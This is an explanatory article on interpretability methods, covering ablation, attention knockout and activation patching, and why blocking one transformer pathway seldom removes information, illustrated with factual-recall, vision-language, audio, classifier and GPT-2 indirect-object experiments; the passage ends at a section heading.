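# Why blocking one information pathway in a transformer rarely removes that information from its outputs

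## How information travels through a transformer and what it means to block a path

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, often learn about an internal part by disabling it, running the network again and comparing the outputs. A large change is good evidence that the part mattered on that input, but a small change is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the part may well have carried information the answer depends on while the same information also reached the output by another route.

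How often this happens, and what an experimenter may conclude from it, depends on how the network moves information around in the first place.

### The residual stream

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: an attention layer, which consists of several attention heads side by side, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which leaves out some normalisation steps, the vector at position i after layer l is

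xᵢ(l) = xᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

where a is the output of the attention layer and m the output of the MLP. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Any part that adds to it, whether an attention head, a whole attention layer, an MLP or a single neuron, counts as a component.

The usual picture of the residual stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; later components read what earlier ones have added. An addition stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this. So a fact added in layer 3 is, by default, still there in layer 20, and any number of components in between can use it.

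After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that each layer contributes a separate amount to each logit if a final scaling factor is held fixed.

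### Only attention moves information between positions

An MLP works on one position at a time. It takes the vector at position i, and its output goes back to position i. Attention is different. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds to the stream a weighted mix of what it finds at those places. The weights come from

softmax(q · k / √(d/H) + M)

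where q is a vector computed from the receiving position, k one computed from the position it might draw on, d the length of the stream vector and H the number of heads. M is a mask. It is zero for permitted pairs and minus infinity for positions later in the text, which keeps information from flowing backwards. When the weight is substantial, researchers say that the receiving position "attends to" the other.

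Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so it can learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" and not much more. Recent work on models that process images as well as text, such as *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), starts from the same premise.

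For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the correct continuation is "Rome". The network computes its answer at the last position, "in", where the vector initially contains no information about the Colosseum. Attention has to bring that information there, but it can take more than one step. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes direct connections between a source token and a destination token from indirect ones that run through the tokens between them. Here, "is" can attend to "Colosseum" in an early layer, and "in" can attend to "is" in a later one. A token that can pass on the source's information in this way is a relay token. The paper adds that softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero to a permitted position, so the tokens in between always give the source some weight, even when it is irrelevant to them.

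A pathway is a chain of components and positions along which information can travel from an input token to the output, and a transformer has a great many of them. GPT-J, one of the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, has 28 layers. If we treat "Colosseum" as a single token and count attention layers instead of individual heads, information can move from "Colosseum" directly to "in" in any of the 28 layers. It can also move to "is" in one layer and then to "in" in any later layer, which adds 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 routes. With ten tokens in between, there are 3,780 such two-step routes, plus all the longer ones. Most of these presumably carry almost no information, but a single block closes only a small share of the possible routes.

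### How researchers block a path

The least selective way to block a path is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with a value that does not depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text. All three stop the component from passing on any information about the current input, so they block every pathway that runs through that component.

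These ablation methods differ in how much they disrupt the rest of the network. Later components have adapted to a certain range of inputs, and a zero may fall well outside it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give relevant later components inputs they have not adapted to, and found that a cut-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well under zero ablation. Mean ablation can also produce unfamiliar values. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a value the pair never takes. Resampling avoids this problem, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some researchers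 prefer it for that reason. But a resampled value carries information about the wrong text, so it can mislead the rest of the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this "spoofing" and proposes replacing the component's output with the constant that hurts performance least. Because this constant tells the network no more about the input than the other replacements do, any extra harm they cause must come from spoofing. More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, have treated zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention.

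Attention knockout is narrower. It leaves every component running but sets the mask M to minus infinity for a chosen pair of positions, in every head of a layer, so that the attention weight between them becomes exactly zero. Because softmax weights sum to one, the other weights grow, which slightly changes the mix of everything else the position receives. The experimenter has to judge how many layers to cover. Geva and colleagues blocked five neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-J, which leaves 23 layers in which the last position can still attend to the source, as well as every relay through other positions. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, blocks either all layers or a window of them, and explains that it uses a window because information could bypass a single blocked layer.

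Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a prompt about the Colosseum. A researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves an internal value, such as the output of one MLP. The researcher then runs the network on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that MLP's output with the saved one, and checks whether the logits have shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris", before repeating the procedure for the next MLP. What the experiment can detect depends on the prompt that supplies the saved value. Patching from the Louvre prompt tests where the network handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests where it handles the language. Resample ablation is activation patching from an altered prompt into an intact run, as in these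 examples, but researchers also patch in the other direction to restore a corrupted run.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose an experimenter changes a component Z from its natural value to z′ on an input u and measures an output Y, typically the logit of the answer. McGrath and colleagues define two quantities for this experiment.

Total effect = Y(u | Z = z′) − Y(u)

Direct effect = Y(u | Z = z′, M = m(u)) − Y(u)

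In the first, everything after Z can change in response. In the second, M stands for all the other components (not the attention mask), and the experimenter holds each at the value m(u) it had in the intact run. The direct effect is the component's own contribution to the logits, while the total effect also includes the changes this causes in later components. Mueller calls the change that follows an activation patch an "indirect effect", though by these definitions it is a total effect.

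A component's direct effect can be zero when its total effect is large, and vice versa. A component at the "Colosseum" position has no direct effect on the next token, because the prediction is computed from the last position and only attention can move information there. Its total effect may still be very large. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a toy model that takes an input u and sets x = u. The output is y = x + f, where f is 0 if x equals u and equals u otherwise. With u = 1, the intact output is 1. Setting x to 0 while holding f at 0 lowers y to 0, so the direct effect is −1. If f is free to respond, it becomes 1 and y returns to 1. The total effect is then zero, and an experimenter who measured only that would conclude that x did nothing.

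### What it means to remove information

Researchers often say that an intervention "removes" information, which can refer to at least three findings that do not imply one another. In the strict sense, it means that **with the block in place, the output no longer varies with the source.** If F is the blocked network, s is the source token and c is the rest of the input, then F(s, c) = F(s′, c) for every alternative s′ and every c. This is the negation of a standard definition of causal dependence, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses: one variable depends on another if, for at least one setting of everything else, changing the second changes the first.

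The definition suggests testing a block by leaving it in place and changing the source. Suppose a block lowers the probability of "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in" from 0.9 to 0.4. If changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre" under the same block lowers "Rome" to 0.02 and makes "Paris" the most likely answer, information about the landmark is still reaching the output, even though the first drop looked like removal. The model performs worse, perhaps because the replacement value disrupted later components. Correct answers, in turn, don't show that the information remains. A model that has lost all access to a question may still answer half of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and one that outputs "Rome" for every building will be right about the Colosseum.

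A third finding concerns probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states, such as the grammatical category of a word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information that can be extracted from a network's activations. But information that a probe can extract may not affect the model's output. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times better than chance, on the trials where the model answered incorrectly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe's success is good evidence that the information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that it is absent, since a different kind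 of classifier might have succeeded. Even when no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness, a nonlinear one might. A probe also examines only one place in the network, while the output may draw on another.

### Cutting one path and cutting all of them

If swapping the source changes the output, information still gets through, but no finite number of swaps can prove that it never does. We can prove this from the network's structure, because computation in a transformer runs forward without loops. We can trace the output back to the vector at the last position, then to the components that added to it, and so on to the input tokens. If every path from the source to the output contains a blocked link, the output cannot vary with the source. This holds whatever later components do, because they may react to the block but cannot restore information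 that never reaches them.

To block a source token completely, one can replace it or stop every later position from attending to it in every layer. A partial cut leaves some routes open, and two recent experiments leave different ones open. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) stops the surrounding context tokens from attending to a name, but lets the position that produces the answer attend to both. This cut is complete for the context tokens, so they can hold no information about the name. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) stop the answer position from attending to a question in all 36 layers, but leave the tokens in between alone. Those tokens have already attended to the question and the answer position can still attend to them, so Abhinandan and colleagues say that their knockout measures direct read-out of the question rather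 than total access to it.

Blocking one pathway is sometimes nearly enough to remove information from the output, because that pathway is a bottleneck. In the vision-language model of *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, 16 heads at a colon token fetch an internal pointer from an earlier token. When the experimenters blocked those heads' attention to the text, the model kept its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to 16 random heads from the same layers. Researchers have to find such bottlenecks by experiment, and Mueller sees no reason to expect them in advance at the level of single neurons or heads.

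Even a complete cut removes only the influence of one source, and the same fact may still reach the output from another. For example, in the prompt "The Colosseum, which Vespasian began, is in", if no later position can attend to "Colosseum", the output will be the same whichever building is named there, but the model can still infer Rome from "Vespasian".

### Two routes to one output

Suppose two routes, a and b, each carry a 1 when a certain fact is present in the input and a 0 when it is absent. Removing a route means setting its value to 0. The effect of removing one depends on how the network combines the two values.

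| | Output is max(a, b) | Output is a + b |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes intact | 1 | 2 |
| a removed | 1 | 1 |
| b removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

With max(a, b), an experimenter who removes one route at a time sees no effect either time and may conclude that neither route matters, but removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss this case as an OR gate. Mueller connects it to an old problem in the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time and either rock alone would have shattered it.

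With a + b, removing either route lowers the output by 1, so both have a visible effect. But in the second row, where a is removed, the output is still 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is absent. Because the output varies with the fact, it still contains the information by the strict definition, even though the score has halved.

Mueller thinks the additive case is more common in neural networks, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. If so, that helps experimenters somewhat, but the choice of measure can still make one case look like the other. If the model gives the right answer whenever a + b exceeds 0.5, removing either route leaves accuracy unchanged, just as with max(a, b). Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences over accuracy for exploratory work.

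The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Mueller accepts that testing every combination is infeasible and suggests using greedy searches and injecting a signal where it is normally absent to see whether that alone produces the behaviour.

In real transformers, information survives a block in four main ways. Several components or positions may hold parallel copies of it, and the experimenter may have disabled only some of them. Relay tokens may have absorbed it before the block takes effect and can then pass it on. The network may derive it again from other parts of the input, as it could from "Vespasian". Later components may also change their own contributions to the logits and partly offset the block's effect, which researchers call self-repair.

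## Blocking attention edges: factual recall, image questions and a name shortcut

Attention knockout is the most direct test for relay tokens and parallel copies, but the result depends heavily on which connections the experimenter blocks. The experiments below range from blocking connections in a few neighbouring layers of two early language models to blocking them in all 36 layers of a model that answers questions about images.

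### How a knockout changes the attention weights

Take one attention head at the last position of "The Colosseum is in". The head computes a score s for each position it may attend to, and the softmax turns the scores into weights:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The knockout sets the blocked position's score to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the position loses its weight and drops out of the sum in the denominator. If its weight used to be β, every other weight becomes

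αⱼ′ = αⱼ / (1 − β)

Suppose the head gave "Colosseum" a weight of 0.5, "The" 0.3, and "is" and "in" 0.1 each. After the knockout, the weights are 0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The head no longer copies anything from "Colosseum", but it adds twice as much from each of the other tokens. If "Colosseum" had held 0.9 of the weight, the other contributions would have grown tenfold.

A knockout both blocks an attention edge and renormalises the remaining attention weights, and either change can lower performance. In *Direct or Mediated?*, a study of models that process sound, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give this renormalisation as one reason why a knockout alone cannot identify the circuit that carries a piece of information. They add that a small or even negative effect does not show that the blocked path carries nothing.

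### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

In 2023, Geva and colleagues used knockouts to find where a language model gets the information it needs to complete a factual sentence, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They took their prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and kept only those the model already completed correctly. That left 1,209 prompts for a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and 1,199 for the 28-layer GPT-J. Both models are small and old by present standards, but many later knockout studies follow the same design.

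"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked attention from the last position to a group of earlier tokens and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Each block covered a window of layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, centered on each layer in turn. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position seems to take in the relation first and the subject later.

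A drop of 60% is strong evidence that the direct connection in those layers matters. An answer with a probability of 0.5 would fall to 0.2, which may well still be the highest of any token. In GPT-2, the last position can still attend to the subject in the other 39 layers.

Part of the drop is unrelated to the subject. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first token of a prompt substantially hurts performance whatever that token is, and many of their prompts begin with the subject. When they repeated the experiment without blocking the first position, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation tokens across layers 5 to 20 had reduced the probability by about 20%, and now reduced it by less than 5%. They attribute the first-token effect to a positional bias in GPT-like models. Renormalisation may contribute, since blocking the first token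 would greatly increase the weights on all the other tokens in a head that normally puts most of its weight on the first. However, the 40% figure could be too low, because when a prompt opens with a one-token subject, leaving the first position open means the subject isn't blocked at all.

**The size of the window** also affects the result. Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers in both models. Wider windows produced larger drops, and the same two stages appeared in the same order in every case except GPT-2 with a one-layer window, where blocking the relation tokens made no noticeable difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers, so no single layer is essential. Someone who had tested only single layers might have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 completes "Beats Music is owned by" without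 using "is owned by".

Wider windows block more of the alternative routes, but they make it harder to tell where the information moved. Geva and colleagues also expect them to do more damage simply because the model can no longer put its input in context properly. Even the widest window, 21 layers, leaves 27 layers of GPT-2 and 7 of GPT-J in which the last position can attend to the subject directly.

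Blocking an attention edge, over any window of layers, does not remove information that has already moved to another token. Geva and colleagues list this "information leakage" as a limitation of their method, and one of their results shows it happening inside the subject. In GPT-2, they blocked attention from the prompt's last position to every subject token except one. When the open token was the last of the subject, the prediction usually barely changed. When it was an earlier one, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. "Music" can attend to "Beats", so by the middle layers its representation contains what the model needs from both. "Music" therefore acts as a relay token for "Beats", and the last position loses little if it cannot attend to "Beats" directly.

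They also examined what the attention layers added at the last position, counting an "extraction" whenever the top-scoring token in a layer's attention output matched the model's final prediction. This happened in at least one layer of GPT-2 for 68.2% of the prompts, and blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure to 30.2%. For those remaining prompts, the answer must have come from elsewhere. It may have passed through relay tokens, or the model may have guessed it from the relation alone, as it could with "guitar" after "played the".

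### Counting the routes that stay open

Blocking the direct connection in every layer removes the need to choose a window of layers, but information can still pass through intermediate tokens. Suppose a model has 12 layers, and three tokens stand between the source token and the position that produces the answer. Stopping the answer position from attending to the source in every layer closes all 12 direct edges, but leaves the paths through those three tokens open.

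Information from the source can still reach a relay token in one layer and the answer position in any later one. It cannot make both steps in the same layer, because each attention layer reads the stream as the previous layers left it. There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and three relay tokens to choose from, so 3 × 66 = 198 one-relay routes remain. Routes through two relay tokens add 3 × 220 = 660, and routes through all three add 495. Blocking the 12 direct routes therefore leaves 1,353 indirect ones.

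Every route begins with a token attending to the source, so closing all the routes takes far fewer cuts than there are routes. If the experimenter also stops the three relay tokens from attending to the source, no later token can obtain information from it. This blocks 36 more edges, for a total of 48.

These are counts of possible routes, and an open route may carry nothing. The relay token may place almost no attention weight on the source, or it may copy something other than what the answer depends on. Even if it holds the right information, the answer position may not use it. The number of open routes is therefore a poor guide to how much information will survive, which can only be determined by experiment.

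### A question before or after an image

Abhinandan and colleagues studied why models that answer questions about images do worse when the question comes before the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked every direct attention edge from the answer position to the question, then to the image, and then to a random stretch of text of the same length, but left the relays intact. They used 250 pairs of an image and a yes/no question, without selecting them by whether the model answered correctly.

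| Answer position cannot attend to | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked (accuracy) | 0.576 | 0.588 |
| The question (change) | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| The image (change) | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text (change) | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The answer position evidently uses its direct connection to the question when the question comes last. When the question comes first, cutting that connection has no measurable effect, and the connection to the image matters instead. The random-text control makes it unlikely that blocking arbitrary connections would produce these drops. However, it matches the number of blocked tokens and not the attention weight they held, so it does not fully control for renormalisation.

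Accuracy falls by only 0.056, even though the model can no longer attend directly to the question it is answering. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute this to relay tokens, here the punctuation and the yes-or-no instruction that follow the question. On their account, these tokens absorb some of the question's content in the early layers and pass it on, so accuracy does not fall to chance.

The account is plausible, but the accuracy figures are little evidence for or against it, because the model was close to chance before any blocking. Guessing gets half of yes/no questions right, and always answering "yes" can score far higher when most of the correct answers are "yes". *NaturalBench* (2024), the main benchmark that Abhinandan and colleagues use, removes that advantage by pairing every question with two images that require different answers. Chance is 50% for a single image and question,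 and a version of GPT-3.5 without access to the images did no better than chance even after training on half of the benchmark.

If the 250 pairs are balanced in the same way, the model's accuracy with the question last was only 0.088 above chance. The knockout removed 0.056, or 64% of that margin. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.020 to 0.096, so the true loss could be less than a quarter of the margin or all of it. After the knockout the model was right on 133 of the 250 pairs (53.2%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. The result is compatible with the relays preserving much of the question or none of it.

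The other column has the same problem. With the question first, blocking the image lowered accuracy from 0.576 to 0.480, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A wider knockout, covering the whole stretch after the question, lowered accuracy by 0.204, which would put it at 0.372, well below chance. Losing information cannot by itself push accuracy that low on balanced questions, so the wider block probably disrupted the model in some other way. Abhinandan and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence.

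An easier sample would have left more room for accuracy to fall. On NaturalBench as a whole, the same model gets 79.2% of single pairs right with the question last. Zhang and colleagues argue that knockouts are reliable only where the intact model is highly accurate. Like Geva and colleagues, they work mainly with examples the model already solves. This has a drawback, since the examples a model solves reliably may be the ones where it has several routes to the answer. But a drop from 90% to 80% would at least show that most of the information survived.

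#### Bypassed or unused

The change of +0.004 with the question first could mean that the question reaches the answer position through relays, so that the direct edge adds nothing, or that it hardly reaches the answer position at all. Abhinandan and colleagues favour the second explanation. They examined 150 pairs that the model answered correctly with the question last and incorrectly with it first. The share of the answer position's attention that went to the question peaked at 0.068 when the question came first, compared with 0.148 when it came last. In 41% of these pairs, the model settled early on a wrong answer suggested by the image when the question came first, compared with 2% when it came last.

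Hundreds of image tokens follow the question and can attend to it, so they can relay information from it. Abhinandan and colleagues tested what these tokens pick up by asking two different questions about one picture, a living room with a television and a sleeping cat. With the image first, the image tokens had identical vectors for both questions, because they cannot attend to later tokens. With the question first, the vectors differed, and their cosine similarity fell to 0.825 by the last layer. However, 92% to 96% of the change was the same for both questions, and only about 5% was specific to the question asked. In this one example, the image tokens carried much more information about the presence of a question than about what it asked. The relay also complicates the image knockout, which cuts off both the picture and anything the image tokens have absorbed from the question.

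#### Testing the relay itself

Blocking each step of the relay separately is a more informative test. *VLA-Trace* does something similar in models that control robots. One knockout stops image and instruction tokens from attending to each other while the model processes its prompt, and another stops the positions that produce the robot's actions from attending to either.

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to four models that take in audio, blocking three kinds of connection in windows of five layers: from the audio to the answer, from the audio to the text prompt, and from the prompt to the answer. In speech transcription, blocking the direct connection generally did the most damage. In questions about a recording, such as what is making a sound, the two connections through the prompt mattered more than the direct one. The audio-to-prompt connection tended to matter in earlier layers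 and the prompt-to-answer connection in later ones, which is the order needed for the prompt to relay information from the audio to the answer. Blocking only the direct connection would have made it seem that these models make little use of the audio when they answer questions about it. The strength of the pattern varied considerably between models, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that either task relies on one route alone.

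Zhang and colleagues also found relay tokens holding information that the models failed to use. When they joined two recordings end to end and asked about both, accuracy fell sharply. One model, Audio-Flamingo-Next, answered only 43.7% of questions about pairs of spoken commands correctly, though it recognised 96.7% of the commands when it heard them one at a time. Yet a linear probe on the prompt tokens could identify the commands in the joined recordings with up to 80.5% accuracy. The information had reached the relay tokens, but either it went no further or it was in a form that the model could not use for the question. The knockouts don't distinguish between these explanations, because they were run on ordinary benchmark questions and not on the joined recordings.

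### Names and descriptions in a small classifier

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied a model whose accuracy had much more room to fall, and compared many kinds of knockout in the same layers. The model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and generates no text. It takes a text, a question and a list of options, and chooses one option. A special marker token precedes each option, which has a short name and a one-sentence description. Laya computes one score at each marker and selects the option with the highest score. It is an encoder, so its tokens can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

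Users state their rules in the option descriptions, but earlier work had found that Laya tends to follow the option names. Khan and colleagues measured this by moving each name onto the next option's description. Suppose the task is to route customer messages, and a customer complains about an invoice. The billing department's description is still the right choice, but it now has another department's name, and the name "billing" is attached to a different description. A model that picks the option named "billing" has taken the name shortcut. The released version of Laya did so on 52.7% of 951 questions, and a version that Khan and colleagues had trained further on their own examples did so on 58.8%.

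The knockouts used a sample of 320 questions, on which the further-trained version took the shortcut 66.9% of the time. Blocking each marker from attending to its own option's name, in every head of layers 14 to 17 (of 28, counting from zero), reduced that rate to 16.2%. Accuracy on the same questions with the names in their proper places barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%, so the block did not simply break the model. Blocking the markers from attending to the question, the other options or the text changed the shortcut rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window.

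Blocking a path has a large effect here, largely because of which layers are blocked. In layers 0 to 7, the same knockout lowered the rate by no more than 0.6 points. In layers 18 to 21, it left the rate above 50%, because most of the necessary information had already reached the markers. Activation patching shows the same timing. Khan and colleagues copied the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names. Before layer 13, this undid less than 5% of the damage. At layer 16, it undid 90% on the two sets of options used to choose which layers and heads to study, and 70% on two other sets. Restoring the vectors at the name tokens worked well up to layer 15 and had no effect by layer 24.

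#### Many heads, none of them essential

No single head accounts for the shortcut. Khan and colleagues mean-ablated each of the 448 heads separately, and the largest change in the shortcut rate was 8.8 points. On the two other sets of options, where the rate started at 75.0%, ablating the ten most influential heads together lowered it only to 66.9%. Ablating the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names also fell to 41.9%, so those heads affect more than the shortcut.

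The knockout did better because it affected all 64 heads in four layers at once and removed only their connection from marker to name. Layer 16 alone accounted for 41.2 points when Khan and colleagues blocked all its heads. Many heads can do part of the same job in the intact model, so losing any one of them makes little difference. This redundancy doesn't require backup heads, which become important only after another head is removed.

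The attention weights also don't show which individual heads matter. The markers' average attention to the names predicted the effect of a knockout fairly well across windows of four layers (rank correlation 0.73), but not across individual heads (0.01). In one of the two most influential heads, the markers barely attended to the names.

#### What passes through relays, and what does not

When Khan and colleagues stopped the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers, accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. The model needs information about a message to classify it, so that information must have reached the scores another way. They conclude that the tokens of the names and descriptions take it in first and the markers get it from those tokens. Some of it could also pass through Laya's two small attention layers after the encoder, which the knockout did not cover. Skipping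 those layers in the otherwise intact model lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but Khan and colleagues do not report skipping them and blocking the text together.

The name shortcut is different. Information about the name could in principle reach the marker through the description tokens, but the model makes no noticeable use of this indirect route for the shortcut. When Khan and colleagues blocked the direct connection from marker to name in every layer and left the indirect route open, the shortcut rate fell to 3.8%. When they instead blocked the connections between names and descriptions, the rate did not fall at all.

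Another experiment removed two sources of information, separately and together. The figures are for the further-trained version on all 951 questions, with the names in their proper places.

| | Markers can attend to names | Markers cannot attend to names in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions present | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Descriptions deleted | 83.8% | 12.7% |

Removing either source alone changes accuracy by less than three points, but removing both lowers it to 12.7%. Random guessing would score about 25%, which suggests that the combined intervention also pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

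Laya is a small encoder, and its two routes carry different pieces of text rather than copies of one signal, so this result differs somewhat from the simultaneous redundancy that Mueller found missing from the evidence on large language models. The scores also suggest that the routes' contributions add together, even though judging by accuracy alone, either route seems to be enough. With the names swapped, the option with the right name led the option with the right description by a median of 12.2 logits. Blocking the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 increased that lead to 23.0, while blocking the names put the option with the right description ahead by 22.4. When names and descriptions agree, either contribution is large enough to decide the answer, so accuracy doesn't reveal the loss of the other.

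#### A path that training outweighed but did not remove

Khan and colleagues also trained versions of Laya to ignore the names. In part of the training data, they replaced names with letters, numbers or random strings, or moved them onto the wrong descriptions. Moving the names was more effective. When the altered data contained only misplaced names, the model took the shortcut on 6.8% of the questions, compared with 51.6% when it contained only neutral replacements.

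Judging by its behaviour, the model with the full mixture had largely stopped using the names when there was a conflict. Khan and colleagues then blocked the connection from markers to descriptions. The table shows how often each version took the shortcut in the sample of 320. The last two versions saw only two of the four sets of options in training.

| Version of Laya | No block | Names blocked, layers 14–17 | Descriptions blocked, layers 14–17 |
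|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54.1% | 28.1% | 63.4% |
| Further trained | 66.9% | 16.2% | 86.2% |
| Trained with randomised names | 11.2% | 4.7% | 55.9% |
| Further trained, two sets of options | 64.4% | 17.5% | 75.6% |
| Randomised names, two sets of options | 15.9% | 8.4% | 58.1% |

Both versions with randomised names went back to taking the shortcut between 55% and 60% of the time, about as often as the released model. When Khan and colleagues blocked the descriptions in every layer, the rate rose to 68.8% in both. The markers were still picking up the names in the same layers as before. Training had left the path from the names in place but strengthened the influence of the descriptions until it outweighed that of the names. Blocking the name path in these versions would have had an effect of only 6.5 points in one and 7.5 in the other, giving little indication of how much the path could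 still carry.

These results may not generalize. One language model wrote all the questions and supplied the labels, though a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of them. The questions use only four sets of options, and the inputs average 101 tokens, so most tokens are close enough to attend to each other even in the layers where Laya restricts attention to nearby positions. Information might have to take more steps in a longer document. The effects of individual heads come from 80 questions and are within the range of noise, although the large effects of the four-layer knockouts are not. Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve predictions before running the experiments, and nine were wrong. They expected the model to pick up the names in the first third of its layers, but it did so in layers 14 to 19. They also expected ten heads to account for at least half of the effect, but ten heads accounted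 for only 29%.

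## Name-mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small

Unlike Laya's redundant heads, which all contribute at the same time, some heads in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, contribute little until an experimenter removes others. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered these backup heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* while tracing how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

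The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

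### How the model finds the other name

A simple rule for solving the task is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for applying this rule. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to a chosen later component while the other heads keep their original outputs. They took the replacement values from prompts with the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

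The process begins at the second "John", where two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Two induction heads get similar information less directly. They attend to "went", the word after the first "John", where earlier heads have already copied information about that "John". Both pairs mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Patching in outputs from prompts with a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the next group of heads in the chain, while changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8%.

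That next group consists of four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject"). They attend from the last position, "to", back to the second "John" and copy the information to the last position. There it changes the queries of three name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counting from zero. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call these negative name movers.

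The S-inhibition heads are nearly a bottleneck. Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing only the position information gave −0.99, and reversing only the identity of the name gave 1.77. These patches supply misleading information instead of just removing the correct information, so they overstate the effect of ablating the same heads.

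No single S-inhibition head is enough for the task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found that the smallest set of heads scoring at least 0.9 on its measure of sufficiency consists of three of the four S-inhibition heads. No single head scores above 0.073, and no pair scores above 0.466. A replication, *MURANO* (2026), found the same name movers and negative heads, but confirmed the influence of the S-inhibition heads on only two of the three name movers. Patching their path to the third, head 9.6, slightly raised the logit difference.

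If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, the model should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7% without it. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

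### Removing the name movers

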